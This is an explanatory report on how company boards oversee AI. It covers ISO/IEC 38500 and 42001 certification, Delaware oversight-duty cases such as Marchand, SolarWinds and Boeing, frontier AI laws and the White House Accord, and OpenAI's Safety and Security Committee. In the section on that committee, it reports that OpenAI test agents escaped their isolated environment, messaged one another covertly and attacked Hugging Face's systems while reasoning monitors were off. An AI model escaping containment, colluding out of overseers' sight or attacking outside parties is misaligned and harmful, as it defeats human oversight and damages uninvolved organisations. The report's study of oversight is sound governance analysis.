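The case for certification is that directors otherwise depend heavily on executives' own accounts of how well they manage AI. Outside auditors did not build the system, they return every year, and the certification body can withdraw the certificate. Preparing for an audit also leaves records that a board can ask to see, such as who accepted which risk and why the company left out a control. Clause 5.5.2 of ISO/IEC 38500:2024 supports this reasoning, noting that being able to verify conformance helps an organisation to be considered trustworthy. Certification is therefore useful evidence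 for a board that wants to know whether managers follow a process at all.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is spreading, but the official figures don't show exactly how fast. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's copy of ISO's certificate statistics, covers 16 standards but not this one. Other evidence comes mostly from the industry itself. By March 2026 the certifier BSI (2026) had accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies, and it reported rapidly growing demand for its own service. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that four certifiers had accreditation from the joint Australian and New Zealand body in September. KPMG (2026), whose Canadian firm gained a certificate in August, finds that boards and regulators increasingly ask who is accountable for AI, but it also advises clients on the subject. These reports are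 evidence of supply and interest, but they do not measure whether certified companies make fewer harmful decisions with AI.

A board that is offered a certificate as reassurance should therefore also ask for the scope, the statement of applicability, the risk criteria and the auditors' findings. It should do the same with a supplier's certificate. If the vendor of the hiring tool had one, it would cover the vendor's own management system, and the retailer would still need to test the tool on its own applicants.

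## Does the model meet boards' legal duties, and does board oversight work in practice?

ISO/IEC 38500 is voluntary, but directors also owe legal duties to their company. The nearest legal counterpart to the EDM model is the duty of oversight in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* describes it as a duty to try in good faith to set up a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting. The duty is much narrower than the model, and shareholders rarely win lawsuits over it.

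### Delaware's duty of oversight

The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over charges that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit against the directors and explained when directors are liable for misconduct they failed to notice. He called this claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Under the current test, directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a board-level reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to heed it. Both grounds require bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough.

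*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known claim to survive on the first ground. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received repeated warnings, but the board minutes gave no sign that they had passed these on. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. It did not decide whether the directors were liable.

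The Court of Chancery, however, dismissed the shareholders' claim in the SolarWinds case (2022). Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The board had given cybersecurity to two committees, but according to the shareholders, the full board did not discuss it for about two years before the attack came to light. The court reasoned that the reporting system was poor but existed, and that the shareholders had identified no law that the directors knowingly let the company break.

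After two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a claim that Boeing's board had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. The company then overhauled its oversight, and the board created an aerospace safety committee, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued again. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed that claim on 13 August 2026, as Nelles, Traps and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), plaintiffs who rely on a warning sign must show that it clearly pointed to illegality or impending damage to the company, that directors consciously ignored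 it, and that it was closely related to the harm.

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. The nearest rulings concern other subjects or other kinds of claim:

- In July 2025 a claim for $8 billion against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, perhaps the first such trial of a public company's director, as a contributor to CLS Blue Sky Blog notes. It concerned users' privacy, and the parties settled on the second day.
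- In September 2025 the court let an oversight claim over the drug maker Teligent go ahead, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026).
- In 2026 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick granted partial summary judgment in a case about false claims for an AI product. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) treats it as a warning to companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. The claim was for fraud, so it did not test how a board had supervised anything.

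A future court would probably first ask how central the AI system was to the business. In that respect, the lender's loan model looks much more like food safety at Blue Bell than a tool that summarises meetings does.

### More than the legal minimum

A board could satisfy Delaware law and still fall well short of the EDM model.

| Task | What the model advises | What can make Delaware directors liable for poor oversight |
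|---|---|---|
| Direct | Assign responsibility, set strategies and policies, require timely reports | Making no good-faith effort to set up reporting on a central risk |
| Monitor | Check performance and compliance, and adjust | Consciously ignoring a serious warning |
| Evaluate | Keep judging current and planned uses as circumstances change | A poor judgement alone does not, if directors acted in good faith |
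| Engage stakeholders | Consult people with an interest in the technology and tell them of breaches | Failing to consult does not |

In SolarWinds, the directors won even though their board had discussed a central technology risk so rarely that it could hardly claim to have monitored it in the sense of ISO/IEC 38500. The standard sets out good practice, but falling short of it does not by itself make directors personally liable, which was the question before the court. Courts keep the threshold for liability high partly because directors who feared paying for every accident might refuse to serve or avoid all risk.

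Following the model can still help directors in court. Debevoise advises boards to assign responsibility for the most important risks, maintain ways to escalate and fix problems, and record, at the time, how directors engaged with what they heard. A board that runs the EDM loop properly does all of this. Shareholders considering a suit can demand certain company records, so whether a claim gets past its first stage may depend on minutes and reports.

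The same records can count against a board. Suppose the lender's alarm goes off three months in a row, the chief risk officer warns that the refusals are unlawful, and the minutes show directors noting each report but taking no action. The reporting system would defeat a claim that the board had none, but its records would support a claim that directors ignored the warnings. Adopting an ISO standard does not give directors immunity under Delaware law. Winning an oversight case also does not end other litigation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* notes that a separate federal suit over Boeing's disclosures is still pending.

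### Rules for frontier AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, now face more specific demands. Most duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and six companies have signed a voluntary agreement with the White House.

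| Text | Status | Main demands | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The company; directors must also receive certain reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The company |
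| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | The company |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor | The company and an independent board committee |

SB 53 gives directors one report that managers cannot simply withhold. A large developer must have an anonymous internal channel for employees' safety concerns and must share those concerns and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This sharing requirement does not cover an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

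The Accord goes further on paper. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its fourth layer as an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but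 it creates no regulatory requirement.

In ISO/IEC 38500's terms, the committee mostly monitors. The auditor checks whether the controls work, but someone still has to decide how much risk the controls should allow, and the Accord's four layers do not clearly give that decision to the board. A board that followed the EDM model would make that decision before the audit.

SB 53 does not mention ISO/IEC 38500 or ISO/IEC 38507. It requires developers to describe how they take account of international standards, so a company could cite these two. Accounts of the other three texts do not mention either standard.

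These laws may also make oversight claims easier to bring. The SolarWinds shareholders could not point to any law that the directors had knowingly let the company break. Under SB 53, a developer can face penalties for departing from its own published framework, so a board that knew of such a breach and did nothing would be in a weaker position than the SolarWinds directors were. But the penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 is narrower than its earlier safety policy. The earlier policy covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one largely covers models it releases.

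### Does board attention improve results?

The evidence that board oversight of IT helps companies comes mainly from surveys of directors. Jewer and McKay (2012), in *Antecedents and Consequences of Board IT Governance*, surveyed 188 corporate directors across Canada. Boards with more IT competence were more involved in governing IT, and directors on more involved boards reported that IT contributed more to the organisation's performance. Turel and Bart (2014), in *Board-level IT governance and organizational performance*, analysed answers from 171 board members and found that stronger board-level IT governance was associated with better performance, including in organisations that depended less on IT.

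That second result counts against the view that only technology-heavy companies need an attentive board. But neither survey can show that board attention caused the performance, because successful companies may have more time and money for governance.

A survey could find a clear correlation between board attention and company results even if attention had no effect on results. If, for example, 60 of 100 successful companies could afford an attentive board but only 40 of 100 struggling ones could, then 60% of the companies with attentive boards would be successful, against 40% of the rest. Surveys that ask directors to rate both their own diligence and their company's results may inflate the correlation further, since a director who is pleased with the company is likely to score both highly.

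No study appears to have tested ISO/IEC 38507 itself. Both surveys predate it and measured board involvement in IT generally. A convincing test would follow companies that adopted the AI standard and similar companies that did not, from before adoption to some years after, and compare outcomes such as harmful decisions or the time taken to correct them. Such a test would be hard to run because no register lists the companies that use the standard.

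Recent surveys describe what boards do with AI but provide little evidence about results. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, cites the Board Value Index of summer 2026, in which 49% of directors were reviewing which board decisions should stay with people as AI improves. The index comes from Board Intelligence, which employs Jørgensen. The same article cites a July 2026 Deloitte survey, in which nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised the use of AI in board work, and most had no AI policy for the board. These figures concern directors' own use of AI, and a board that bans chatbots from its meetings might still supervise the company's AI well.

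### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A more basic objection to the model is that directors see what managers choose to show them. Directors work part-time, meet a few times a year and rely heavily on management's papers. The board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, may have heard nothing about listeria because managers kept the test results to themselves. The same thing could happen more easily with AI, because few directors could recognise that a test was missing.

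In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. That September Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. It still relied largely on managers for information. According to The Decoder, senior management would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases.

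The committee now sits under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also advises the US government's AI testing centre. According to the Foundation's announcement, the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, and Kolter is its chair. The members named in 2024 also included Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

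The committee has used its power over releases. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Kolter said its requests for more information had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee, so it is hard to judge whether the delays made the models safer.

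The evidence on information is less reassuring. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, gives the sequence:

- From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board.
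- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later.
- About 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

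Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. The power to delay a release could not have prevented this attack, because the models were still being tested. The committee would have needed a rule that serious incidents during testing be reported to it, and the authority to stop the tests. ISO/IEC 38500:2024 leaves it to the company to write such a rule.

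The incident also complicates the objection. In the first days after the attack, managers did not know that OpenAI's models had carried it out, so the board would not have learned this from more honest briefings. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations, so better monitoring at the engineering level had to come before better briefings.

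Not For Private Gain also finds no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has dedicated staff. It criticises the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's, since Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. The appointment of Christiano, who will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, seems to improve this. But one more independent expert does not replace a staff, and a committee without its own analysts will struggle to tell which reports are missing.

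### Other sources of information

The most direct way for boards to reduce their dependence on management is to have outsiders check the systems. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols provide for on-site work, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to resolve disputes. These assessments go well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which examines the management system. They will help the board most if the assessors can choose what to examine and take their findings straight to the committee. If the company alone set the scope, directors would again see what managers had selected.

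Direct reporting lines give the board information that someone in the company already has. The board can take charge of hiring and dismissing the head of internal audit or the chief risk officer, and can require them to meet its committee without the chief executive present. SB 53's quarterly reports from employees work on the same principle. At Blue Bell, a standing order that laboratory staff send every positive listeria test to a board committee would have informed the board even though managers stayed silent. Direct reporting helps less with problems that staff have not recognised, such as the messages passing between OpenAI's agents in May.

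Jørgensen proposes a newer remedy, in which directors use AI themselves to analyse company data, test management's assumptions and look for risks that the board papers leave out. Jørgensen expects this to narrow the gap in knowledge between boards and executives, and suggests that courts and investors may come to judge directors on what they could have learned from such tools. A director at the lender who had access to the loan decisions themselves could use AI to break down a quarter's decisions by customer group in an afternoon, which would once have required a team of analysts. An AI system given only the board papers can spot a contradiction in them, or a figure that has disappeared since last quarter, but it cannot recover data that managers never supplied. Akin Gump also warns that AI makes errors that users cannot identify without expertise, so a board still needs at least one director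 who understands the subject.

Each remedy costs money and loses some goodwill, and a small organisation will not be able to adopt them all. For a system that can do serious harm, the strongest combination is probably an outside assessor with real access and a channel for employees to report concerns to the board, because the two detect different failures.

### Harm to people outside the organisation

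An AI system can hurt people who have no connection with the company that runs it. A critic could object that ISO/IEC 38500:2024 puts the organisation's purpose first and so encourages a board to consider harm to outsiders only when it threatens the organisation, for example through fines or lost customers. The board would then give little weight to harm that is spread thinly over many strangers or that nobody traces back to the company.

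The 2024 edition's principles of social responsibility and stakeholder engagement partly address harm to outsiders, and an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 can add evidence of it. A board that followed this advice would learn of many harms that its accounts do not record. But the board would still decide how much those harms matter, and outsiders would have no vote. Consultation also works poorly for people who cannot know in advance that a system will affect them. Hugging Face, for example, was not a party to OpenAI's tests and had no reason to expect an attack from them.

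Delaware's duty of oversight does not fill this gap, because directors owe it to the company. The *Marchand* claim concerned the outbreak's damage to Blue Bell. Any money recovered would have gone to the company, so the families of the three people who died had to rely on other law.

OpenAI's restructuring offers a stronger remedy than consultation. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors must base safety and security decisions only on its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not on shareholders' financial interests. This makes the interests of people outside the company part of its purpose, where ISO/IEC 38500 would give them the most weight. The effect depends on which decisions count as safety and security, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides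 this.
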